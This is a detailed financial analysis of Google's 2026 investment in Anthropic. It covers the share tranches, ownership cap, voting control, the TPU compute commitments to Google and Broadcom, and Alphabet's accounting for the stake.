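The courts and regulators had examined an investment of about $3 billion. On 24 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Google would invest up to $40 billion more. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Google would invest $10 billion in cash immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. Google would also support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* reports that Amazon had announced a similar deal earlier that week, with $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later.

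The $350 billion valuation excluded the money Anthropic had recently raised and matched the valuation from a funding round in February. Google's $10 billion therefore bought less than 3% of the company. On 28 May, Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). Without that money, Anthropic was valued at $900 billion, more than two and a half times the valuation Google had announced five weeks earlier.

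This doesn't prove that Google got special treatment. Google and Anthropic signed the contract in March, when the February price was only weeks old, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026), which draws on the October prospectus. Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same preferred shares under an agreement signed in April. But both companies were also selling Anthropic computing capacity, and Anthropic may have accepted a lower share price to get more of it. The FTC's staff had seen signs of such a link in earlier deals.

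### The March agreement

Under the March agreement, Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting Series G-2 preferred shares. Google also agreed to provide a financing facility, from which Anthropic can request money at any time until December 2030. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had drawn nothing.

Anthropic has to meet two kinds of condition before it can draw the money. One concerns certain computing agreements with third parties, and the other requires revenue over the preceding twelve months to reach set targets. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it has exceeded these targets in the past.

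Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the revenue targets blacked out in the contracts that Anthropic attached to its prospectus, along with several of the prices at which financing converts into shares. American securities rules let a company withhold contract terms that it treats as confidential and not material. Outsiders therefore can't check how demanding the targets are, or whether they rise between now and 2030.

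A target based on the past twelve months' revenue is harder for a fast-growing company to meet than one based on its current pace. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter. At the third-quarter pace, a full year would bring in about $68 billion. But revenue over the twelve months to September was at most $38 billion, because Anthropic earned only $4.6 billion in all of 2025. A twelve-month target also protects Anthropic if sales drop, since one poor quarter makes up only part of the total.

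Google can also defer the funding that depends on revenue. The money is still due later, but the delay could hurt a company that had planned to pay a large bill with it.

### Is the further financing $20 billion or $30 billion?

Rijo puts the funding that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion, while Zinner puts the further financing at $20 billion. The best explanation is that the original amount was $30 billion and $20 billion remained after Google took part in the Series H round in May.

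No published account of the filing gives Google's exact contribution to that round, but reports together suggest about $10 billion. Bloomberg reported that Google put in "several billion dollars" as part of its earlier commitment. Augment's investor guide, *Anthropic's S-1*, states that the round included $15 billion that big cloud companies had already promised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives Amazon's share of that as $5 billion, which leaves $10 billion for Google if no other cloud company was involved.

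Lichtenberg reports that Google had put about $23 billion into Anthropic before the listing. Subtracting the first $3 billion or so and the $10 billion of Series G-2 shares again leaves about $10 billion.

Amazon's accounts show that buying Anthropic shares reduced the amount of further financing it had left to provide. Amazon had promised up to $20 billion, and after it bought $5 billion of Series H shares, it told its shareholders that $15 billion remained available. If Google's purchase worked the same way, its facility fell from $30 billion to $20 billion even though Anthropic had drawn none of it.

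By the time the listing was complete, the $40 billion broke down like this:

| Part of the commitment | Amount | Position after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Series G-2 preferred shares | About $10 billion | Paid |
| Series H preferred shares, May 2026 | About $10 billion, by inference | Paid |
| Class N shares at the listing | About $10 billion | Paid on 20 November 2026 |
| Financing that Anthropic can still request | Up to $10 billion | Available until December 2030, with conditions |

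Google has therefore paid about three-quarters of the $40 billion. Including the first $3 billion, its total investment is about $33 billion.

### The purchase at the listing

The March agreement gave Google an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N shares when Anthropic went public, at the same price as everyone else. Any purchase would reduce the facility by the same amount, so the option didn't add to the $40 billion.

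Google had not used the option when Anthropic updated its prospectus on 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reported that eight days later Anthropic named Google as one of seven buyers in a $26 billion private placement. The others were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Each buyer committed separately, so none had to make up the difference if another dropped out.

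The number of shares depended on the listing price. Anthropic's preliminary filing assumed $74, the middle of the expected range, and $10 billion would have bought 135,135,135 shares at that price, as EconoTimes reported. The final price was $83:

- $10 billion ÷ $74 = about 135.1 million shares
- $10 billion ÷ $83 = about 120.5 million shares

Google therefore got almost 11% fewer shares for the same money. The sale closed on 20 November, the day after trading began. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which uses the final prospectus, confirms that Google paid about $10 billion and that the remaining financing fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

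This exchange gave Anthropic $10 billion at once and removed the need to meet revenue targets or wait for Google's approval to receive it. Google gave up the right to defer that part of the money. In return, it got shares immediately, at a price that was below the market price by the time the sale closed. Anthropic's stock ended that day at $88.91.

Only $13.5 billion of the $26 billion placement added to the financing that Anthropic had already arranged with its suppliers Google and AMD. Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion came out of commitments the two companies had already made.

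### The 14.99% cap and rollover notes

Google's contract limits its ownership of Anthropic to 14.99%, which matches the 15% ceiling in the 2025 court papers. If a purchase would take Google over the limit, Google still pays the full amount but gets only as many shares as the limit allows. The rest of the money becomes a rollover note, an interest-free loan to Anthropic.

Amazon, for example, has a 12% cap. At the time of the October prospectus, $6.2 billion of its older loans to Anthropic had not converted into shares because they would have taken Amazon over the cap. Anthropic paid no interest on that money but still owed the principal.

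Google appears to have received only shares, and no note, for its purchase at the listing. Anthropic (2026) announced at closing that the seven buyers had received 313,253,007 shares. At $83 a share, $26 billion would buy 313,253,012, and rounding down each buyer's order would account for a difference of about five shares. If the cap had reduced Google's order, the total would have been lower.

The cap is also unlikely to affect the last $10 billion. If Anthropic drew all of it at $83 a share, Google would get another 120.5 million shares and own about 14% of the shares now in existence. Using that share count, the full $10 billion would take Google over the cap only if the share price were below about $37. At $30, $10 billion would buy 333 million shares, but the cap would allow only about 273 million. Those would cost $8.2 billion, and the other $1.8 billion would become a note.

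Google may have more room under its limit than these calculations suggest. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's existing shares at the listing despite its 12% cap, and Lichtenberg reports that Amazon had not waived the cap. The contracts therefore probably measure ownership against a larger total that includes shares Anthropic may have to issue later.

Google can waive the contractual 15% cap on its stake, so Fortune's description of the stake in June 2026 as "hard-capped" is too strong. Investors sometimes want such a limit because a larger holding can bring extra accounting or regulatory duties. The cap does little to protect Anthropic from Google, since Google can lift it. Anthropic's main protection is that Google's shares don't carry votes.

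### What Google owns now

Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic consists of 1.77 billion shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the $83 listing price, they were worth about $147 billion. Google had paid roughly $33 billion for them, so its paper gain was about $114 billion.

Before the listing, Google was projected to own 13.7% of Anthropic, a stake that would have been worth about $148 billion at $83 a share. The stake fell to 13.4%, mainly because the higher price gave Google fewer shares for its $10 billion and because Anthropic sold about 155 million more shares to the public than it had planned. The banks running the sale also bought all 147 million extra shares they had an option to buy, which reduced Google's stake to about 13.2% or 13.3%.

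All these percentages are based on outstanding shares, meaning those that already exist. A fully diluted count also includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock awards or to Amazon if it converts its remaining notes. The difference is large:

| Count | Total shares | Value of Anthropic at $83 | Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, before the banks' extra shares | About 13.2 billion | About $1.1 trillion | 13.4% |
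| Outstanding, if Amazon converted all its notes | About 14.7 billion | About $1.2 trillion | About 12% |
| Fully diluted, as implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation | About 18 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Just under 10% |

Google's holding is worth its 1.77 billion shares multiplied by the share price, whichever total number of shares is used to calculate the percentage. Multiplying 13.4% by $1.5 trillion, which gives about $200 billion, would be a mistake because the percentage leaves out future shares and the valuation appears to include them.

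Fortune's June estimate probably had a similar problem. It multiplied the 14% from the 2025 court documents by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation to get roughly $135 billion. The filings allow a direct count of Google's shares, which gives a lower value for June. Google had about 1.65 billion shares before the listing, counted after the apparent ten-for-one split, and they were worth about $97 billion at the Series H price.

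Most of the holding's value comes from Google's earliest and smallest investments. The figures below are estimates, which assume the ten-for-one split and a $10 billion purchase in Series H:

| When Google invested | Amount paid | Shares held now | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | About $3 billion | At least 1.04 billion | At least $86 billion |
| Series G-2 | About $10 billion | At most 440 million | At most $36 billion |
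| Series H | About $10 billion | About 170 million | About $14 billion |
| Listing | About $10 billion | About 120 million | About $10 billion |

The first two rows are limits because the price of the Series G-2 shares has to be estimated. Anthropic had about 15.3 billion fully diluted shares just before the Series H round. It probably had fewer when it agreed the Series G-2 price, so the $350 billion valuation works out to at least $23 a share, and $10 billion bought no more than about 440 million shares. Nearly all of Google's other shares must have come from its first $3 billion. That investment has grown at least 28-fold in value, while the $10 billion Google paid in May has grown by about 40%.

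### Who controls Anthropic

Google's preferred shares became Class N shares when Anthropic listed, so Google can vote only where the law requires it. Delaware law, for instance, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on a charter change that would damage that class's particular rights. Google would not have a vote in an ordinary election of directors.

The founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many other shares the company issues. The founders can therefore win an ordinary vote even if every other stockholder opposes them.

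The general vote fills only three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The Trust elects the other four directors through its Class T shares, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. According to Zinner, the Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, before the listing.

The Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Google has no part in this process, so its investment doesn't give it a route to the board through the Trust.

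Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they can overrule the Trust if employees join them. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have no financial value and vote only on certain matters. Rijo found that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a competitor, so a rival can't gain the votes by hiring them.

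If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust is a weaker check on the founders than one would expect from its four board seats. That doesn't help Google, because it has no vote in the general election or the Trust's decisions.

Google would have little formal power even if its shares carried votes. Excluding the Class N shares held by Amazon, Google and the other placement buyers, Anthropic has at most about 9.5 billion Class A shares. If Google's 1.77 billion shares were added to these, Google would have about 16% of the group's votes. The group has only 49.9% of the general vote, so Google would have about 8% of the total, too little to outvote the founders.

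The shares generally gain votes when Google sells them to an unrelated buyer, so someone who bought the whole stake would get the roughly 8% of votes that Google can't use.

### Google's influence as an investor

Google still has some influence through its contracts. It can defer funding that depends on Anthropic's revenue, and the computing conditions tie another part of Anthropic's plans to Google's funding. If those conditions concern capacity built on Google's chips, they also give Anthropic a financial reason to keep using Google's hardware. The side letter that the CMA examined in 2024 also gave Google a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management.

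Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The power to delay funding also matters less than it did in the spring, when Google's further commitment was $30 billion, almost half of what Anthropic raised in the Series H round. Only $10 billion of that commitment is left. Anthropic expects to net about $117 billion from the listing and the placement, and Mowshowitz counted another $131 billion that it already had in October.

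Anthropic could pay its bills for some time without Google's money. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, or almost $6 billion a month. The last $10 billion from Google would cover less than two months of this. If Google delayed it, Anthropic could use its own cash or try to sell more shares.

Google could also pressure Anthropic by threatening to sell its stake. It owns more shares than the 1.127 billion that investors bought in the public offering, and suddenly selling that many could push the price down and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. But carrying out the threat would be expensive for Google, because a 10% fall in the share price from $83 would reduce the value of its holding by almost $15 billion.

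Google's stake in Anthropic also gives it a reason to want Anthropic to do well, which may restrain Google when the two companies compete. Google has a different kind of power as a supplier, because Anthropic can replace $10 billion of investment much more easily than a large supply of TPUs. Anthropic has also promised to pay Google a minimum sum for computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity.

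## The computing contracts: what five gigawatts means and what Anthropic owes

Anthropic has to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing capacity between April 2026 and July 2033. Announcements and press reports usually describe the deals in gigawatts, most often citing five. The dollar and gigawatt figures are hard to match because the gigawatt figures come from several announcements that probably overlap, and the published contract terms don't include how much capacity the $121.3 billion buys.

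### From one million chips to five gigawatts

Anthropic announced the first of the big deals in October 2025, in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*. It planned to use up to one million TPUs, valued the expansion at tens of billions of dollars, and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Because one million was a maximum, the announcement did not show how many chips Anthropic had to take.

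Some of this capacity seems to have come through Broadcom, the American chip company that works with Google to design and produce TPUs. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in March 2026 that the company had made a very good start to the year in supplying Anthropic with one gigawatt of TPU capacity, according to Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals* (2026). This capacity is probably much of the gigawatt that Anthropic had announced the previous October, since both statements concern TPUs arriving in 2026.

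In early April, Anthropic (2026) announced a new agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, called this the company's biggest compute commitment so far. Anthropic did not give an exact figure, but Broadcom told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom. Broadcom added in the same filing, as Verdict reported, that Anthropic's use of this capacity depended on its continued commercial performance, so the 3.5 gigawatts could still shrink.

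The five-gigawatt figure came later that month, with the news of Google's $40 billion investment. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google Cloud had agreed to provide Anthropic with five gigawatts of computing capacity over five years, and that several more gigawatts could follow.

| Announced | Capacity | Supplier named | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Up to one million TPUs, well over 1 gigawatt | Google Cloud | 2026 |
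| Early April 2026 | "Multiple gigawatts", about 3.5 of them through Broadcom | Google and Broadcom | From 2027 |
| 24 April 2026 | 5 gigawatts, possibly more later | Google Cloud | Over five years |

### Do the deals overlap?

Broadcom described its 3.5 gigawatts as part of the multiple gigawatts that Anthropic had committed to, so those two figures should not be added together. Quartz reported that the five-gigawatt arrangement "builds on" the agreement from earlier in April, which could mean that it includes the 3.5 gigawatts or adds to them.

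If the five gigawatts include Broadcom's 3.5, Google Cloud would supply the other 1.5 directly. That fits the April announcement, under which Anthropic gets some of the new capacity as a Google Cloud service and some as TPUs supplied through Broadcom. But it is harder to reconcile with the report that Google Cloud would deliver all five gigawatts.

The total could therefore be between five and about 9.5 gigawatts. It is five if that figure covers everything, including the capacity announced in October 2025. It is about 9.5 if the one gigawatt from 2025, the 3.5 from Broadcom and the five from Google Cloud are all separate. A total near the lower end is more likely, because the two April deals involved the same chips and became public within weeks of each other, but none of the three companies has published a breakdown.

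### How much electricity five gigawatts is

A gigawatt is a billion watts. It measures how fast a data centre can draw electricity, in the same way that a kettle's wattage does. A year has 8,760 hours, so the yearly consumption at full use is:

5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 43,800 gigawatt-hours, or about 44 terawatt-hours

An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the same electricity would supply about 4.2 million homes. It is also about as much as New Zealand generates in a year.

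Real consumption would be lower because no data centre runs at its limit all the time. At 80% of full use, five gigawatts of capacity would consume about 35 terawatt-hours a year. It is unclear whether the reported figure covers only the computing equipment or includes cooling.

The October 2025 deal gives a rough idea of how many chips five gigawatts could run. If up to one million TPUs need well over a gigawatt, each chip and the equipment around it draws more than a kilowatt, so five gigawatts would run fewer than five million chips of that generation. Newer chips usually do more calculations for the same electricity, so a gigawatt installed in 2030 should give Anthropic considerably more computing than one installed in 2026.

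### Why the capacity arrives in stages

A large data centre needs land, a building, power, cooling and chips, and some of these take much longer to get than others. Anthropic secures the buildings early and commits to the chips later, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), which draws on the October prospectus. Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Some of its power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, while its equipment leases from Broadcom run for five.

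Committing to the chips last makes sense because they go out of date fastest. A chip that sits in a warehouse while builders finish a substation loses part of its useful life. But a delay at any earlier step also holds up the chips.

"Five gigawatts over five years" need not mean five gigawatts running for the whole five years. The actual timetable is not public. If Google added one gigawatt at the start of each year, Anthropic would have all five only in the last year, and at full use it would consume about 131 terawatt-hours over the period. If all five were available from the first day, it would consume 219 terawatt-hours.

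Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had, and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. The shortage has been expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. That spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations were the two main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. High short-term prices give Anthropic a strong reason to sign long contracts early, even with a supplier that competes with it.

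### What Anthropic owes Google

Anthropic's first public prospectus, of 26 October 2026, put its minimum commitment to Google at about $114.5 billion, and the amended version of 2 November raised it to about $121.3 billion. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites the same figure from the next amendment, filed on 10 November. Google and Anthropic signed the contract in March 2026 and kept amending it through October, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A late amendment is the most likely reason for the extra $6.8 billion.

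The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year over seven years and four months. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that this is about 4% of Alphabet's revenue. It is almost a quarter of Anthropic's annual revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. The actual payments probably start lower and rise as Google delivers more capacity.

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Google the difference. For example, if it had bought $100 billion of capacity by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion. Zinner notes that this top-up payment is subject to adjustments and exceptions, which could reduce it. It isn't clear from the published descriptions whether Google checks the spending every year or only at the end.

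Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) found the same narrow terms in the amendment of 10 November. Neither a drop in demand for Claude nor a cheaper chip from another supplier would release Anthropic. If Gemini took a large share of Claude's customers, Anthropic would need less capacity but would still owe Google the full minimum.

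Sean points out that a supplier such as Google earns revenue from a minimum commitment only as it builds, powers and hands over each block of capacity. If Microsoft delivers late, Anthropic's contract with it allows Anthropic to cancel any undelivered block. The published accounts of the Google contract describe no such right. A long delay might count as a serious breach, or one of the adjustments might lower the minimum, but the public terms leave this open.

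Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The final cost depends on prices, how much capacity arrives, and how and where the suppliers install it. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its prospectus table of contractual obligations. Google is one of several providers, so its share of the money is unknown.

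### The reported $200 billion

Before the prospectus came out, a press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. That is $40 billion a year, well over twice the average annual minimum in the prospectus. Zinner, who had cited the $200 billion figure, concluded that the prospectus can't be used to confirm or correct it, because nothing shows that the two numbers cover the same agreements.

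Both figures could be right. The $121.3 billion is the least that Anthropic must pay, and the $200 billion may be what the two companies expected it to spend. Anthropic has been short of computing for years, so it may well spend far more than the minimum.

The $200 billion may also include the extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. If payments are even, the minimum for the five years from April 2026 to March 2031 comes to about $83 billion, so the extra capacity would have to account for the other $117 billion. This is possible, given its estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, but only if Google received most of that money early. A combination of the two explanations seems more likely than either alone.

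The amended prospectus is a better source than the press report for what Anthropic is legally bound to pay, and it is more recent. The $200 billion figure is at best a rough guide to how much business Google hopes to do.

### Broadcom as landlord and lender

Google Cloud runs TPUs in its data centres and charges Anthropic for their use, while Broadcom leases the equipment itself to Anthropic, which needs somewhere to put it. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. This is separate from the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for 2028 to 2031.

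The lease is part of a strategy Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the sites, arrange the power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips inside them (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic aims to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it.

Broadcom will also accept up to $42 billion of the rent, about a third of the total, as notes. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee every quarter, and Anthropic can issue a note for the amount instead of paying cash, which turns the unpaid rent into a loan. Rijo found that under the agreement, which took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can use the notes only to pay for chips leased from Broadcom and can't take the money as cash.

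The notes are expensive debt, with interest of 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. If it left $1 billion of notes unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.9 billion at the higher one. Broadcom could also end up with Anthropic shares, because the notes can convert into stock.

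Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its listing. It now has so much cash that it may never want to borrow at 9%. It would need the notes most if its revenue fell and cash ran short, but it might not be able to use them then. KSL reports that certain defaults could make much of the remaining rent due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the notes. Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more.

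Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal that a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced on 26 October 2026. A new company set up for the deal will borrow the money, buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries should start in 2027. Broadcom gives the new company a guarantee linked to the chips' later value, up to the amount of the senior loans, which are repaid first. If the chips turn out to be worth much less than planned, Broadcom bears part of the loss.

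In June, Augment described a similar deal, then unconfirmed, in which Blackstone and another investment firm, Apollo, were raising about $36 billion to buy TPUs for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Apollo is not among the lead partners in the October announcement, and it is unclear whether the $63 billion replaced the earlier plan or was in addition to it.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's double role as supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing. Unlike Google, Broadcom does not sell a rival to Claude. It wants to sell as many chips as possible, and KSL reports that Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027.

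### How much Anthropic depends on Google

Anthropic put its signed purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Google's minimum is 13.5% of that. The largest disclosed contracts compare as follows:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Serious breach by Google that it does not remedy |
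| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Serious breach by Amazon that it does not remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | The same for Microsoft, plus any capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $37 billion at full capacity | 90 days' notice, after a fixed period ending in early 2027 |
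| Broadcom (lease) | $125.2 billion | Five years | $25.0 billion | Not reported |

SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, supplies capacity that runs on Nvidia chips. Its contracts look almost as large as Google's but are much less binding. Zinner reports that the fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave after paying only a fraction of the $120.5 billion, but SpaceXAI could leave too, so Anthropic can't rely on this capacity long term as it can on Google's.

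These contracts have also grown quickly. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, drawing on SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus, put the SpaceX deal at $1.25 billion a month, up to a total of $45 billion. By October the maximum total was more than two and a half times as large.

Published totals for all of Anthropic's computing deals differ for similar reasons. The Information's headline was *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Forlini added the estimated TPU purchases for 2028–2031 to the $417 billion of other commitments in the first prospectus and got $542 billion to $567 billion. AIStockWire counted $671.5 billion in mid-November, using the maximum value of each contract, and classed about two-thirds of it as non-cancellable. The $895.4 billion is Anthropic's own total and includes leases and agreements signed after September.

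That total appears to exclude the estimated TPU purchases for 2028 to 2031. Adding them would bring Anthropic's commitments to between $1.02 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

Anthropic now owes Google more in minimum payments than it owes Amazon. Google's total is only 10% higher, but it covers a shorter period, so the yearly average is 50% higher. The two deals look about equal in electrical power, since InterCapital puts Amazon's at up to five gigawatts as well. In April 2026, Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. The minimums don't show how much Anthropic spends with either company, and Amazon may still receive more.

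The CMA cleared the partnership in 2024 partly because Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider. That reason is weaker now that Google is at least close to Amazon in size as a supplier. But Anthropic has gained other large suppliers since then, and none of them accounts for more than about a seventh of its commitments.

Anthropic depends more on Google's technology than on Google Cloud. The equipment it leases from Broadcom is made up of TPUs, so the Google minimum and the Broadcom lease together tie about $246.5 billion, more than a quarter of the $895.4 billion, to one family of chips. The purchases planned for 2028 to 2031 would raise the TPU total to between $371 billion and $397 billion. How much Google earns on the TPUs that Anthropic gets through Broadcom is not public.

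Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns each task to a suitable chip, whether that is a TPU, Amazon's Trainium, or a graphics processor from Nvidia or AMD. Forlini reports that this keeps costs down and makes Anthropic less reliant on any one supplier. But Anthropic can move work only to chips that are available, and it could not easily replace several gigawatts of capacity at short notice.

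If Google delivered late or kept more chips for its own models, Anthropic would probably have to buy short-term capacity at high prices, as it did in the third quarter. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic Direct should eventually make the company less dependent on Google's data centres, but so far its largest known lease is for chips that Google helped to design.

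## The accounts: how money moves between the two companies and how much is disclosed

Alphabet counts Anthropic's payments for computing as Google Cloud revenue and records changes in the value of Google's shares in Anthropic on a separate line called other income. In 2026 the shares have affected Alphabet's profit far more than the payments could have. Alphabet gained a net $127 billion on all its shareholdings in the first nine months of the year, mostly on Anthropic and SpaceX, and sold very little of either.

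### How Alphabet values a private holding

Shares in a private company have no daily market price, and the company may go a year without selling any. According to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its second-quarter report, Alphabet first values a private holding at what it paid. It changes that value when someone buys the same or a similar security from the same issuer, or when the holding has clearly lost value. Alphabet includes the whole change in that quarter's profit, even if it has sold nothing.

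Suppose Alphabet owned 100 shares in a company, valued at $20 each, and the company then sold similar shares to other investors at $50. Alphabet would report a gain of $3,000. If nobody bought any more shares for nine months, the value would stay at $50 a share, however well or badly the business did.

An investor with significant influence over a company generally has to book its share of that company's profits or losses. Alphabet doesn't do this for most of its private holdings. This is consistent with the CMA's finding that Google could not steer Anthropic, although preferred shares can also be exempt from the requirement for technical reasons.

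### The gains in 2026

Molla reported in *Google's business did great* that Alphabet gained $36.9 billion on its investments in the first quarter, largely from private companies like Anthropic and SpaceX. It gained $99.0 billion in the second quarter. After tax, this added $77.1 billion to net income, more than two-thirds of the total, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet lost money on its investments in the third quarter, which Ehsan (2026), in *Alphabet's SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings*, attributes to a fall in SpaceX's share price.

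| Quarter of 2026 | Gain or loss on shareholdings | Alphabet's net income | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $36.9 billion gain | $62.6 billion | Private holdings, in Molla |
| Second | $99.0 billion gain | $112.2 billion | SpaceX and "a private company", in Alphabet's filing |
| Third | $8.7 billion loss | $26.5 billion | SpaceX, according to Alphabet's finance chief, in Ehsan |

The private company is almost certainly Anthropic. In its first-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) listed an upcoming $10.0 billion investment in a private company, plus $30.0 billion that depended on operational and financial milestones through 2030. Google's March agreement with Anthropic has the same amounts, end date and kind of conditions.

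By the end of June, the conditional part had fallen to $20.0 billion. Alphabet spent $22.1 billion on private securities in the first half of the year, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Both figures support the estimate that Google put about $10 billion into Anthropic's Series H round, on top of the $10 billion it paid under the March agreement.

Alphabet does not split its second-quarter gain between Anthropic and SpaceX, but its filing allows a rough estimate. Alphabet revalued $87.9 billion of holdings that were still private, which excludes SpaceX because it had listed in June. Google's roughly 1.48 billion older Anthropic shares must make up nearly all of that sum, because they were worth about $87 billion at the Series H price. That price was $58.90 a share, adjusted for the ten-for-one split that Cape Fear Advisors dates to September 2026. At the February price of at least $23,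 the shares were worth at least $34 billion. If Alphabet had already written them up to the February price, it gained about $50 billion on Anthropic in the second quarter, or half of its total gain.

None of these gains were cash. Alphabet reported net income of $174.8 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operations brought in $84.9 billion in cash. In June, the same quarter as the $99 billion gain, it raised almost $50 billion by issuing stock, partly to pay for AI infrastructure.

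The third quarter shows the method's weakness. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, but it held no new funding round, so Alphabet had no new price to use. Amazon, which values its Anthropic preferred shares in a similar way, adjusted their value by only $39 million that quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

SpaceX shares already had a market price, which fell by $20. Alphabet owned 555,043,560 of them, according to 界面's Chinese-language report *谷歌母公司Alphabet三季度13F持仓规模达883亿美元，SpaceX为第一大持仓* (2026), so it lost about $11.1 billion on SpaceX. Its overall loss was $8.7 billion, so its other holdings must have gained about $2.4 billion.

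Cape Fear Advisors observed in July, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, that an investor's gain can be a charge for the company it invests in. Anthropic owes Amazon's convertible notes as debt, so as they rose in value, it recorded $94.3 billion of charges in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Google holds shares and no notes, so its gains have no matching loss in Anthropic's accounts.

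### What changes after the listing

Alphabet will probably now value its Anthropic stake at the market price every quarter. As soon as SpaceX listed, Alphabet valued its stake in that company at close to the full share price, even though it could not yet freely sell the shares.

Google's Class N shares do not trade, but they generally become Class A shares when sold, so the Class A price is the obvious guide to their value. Even under the old method, Alphabet would have to write up its stake, because Google bought Class N shares at $83 on 20 November.

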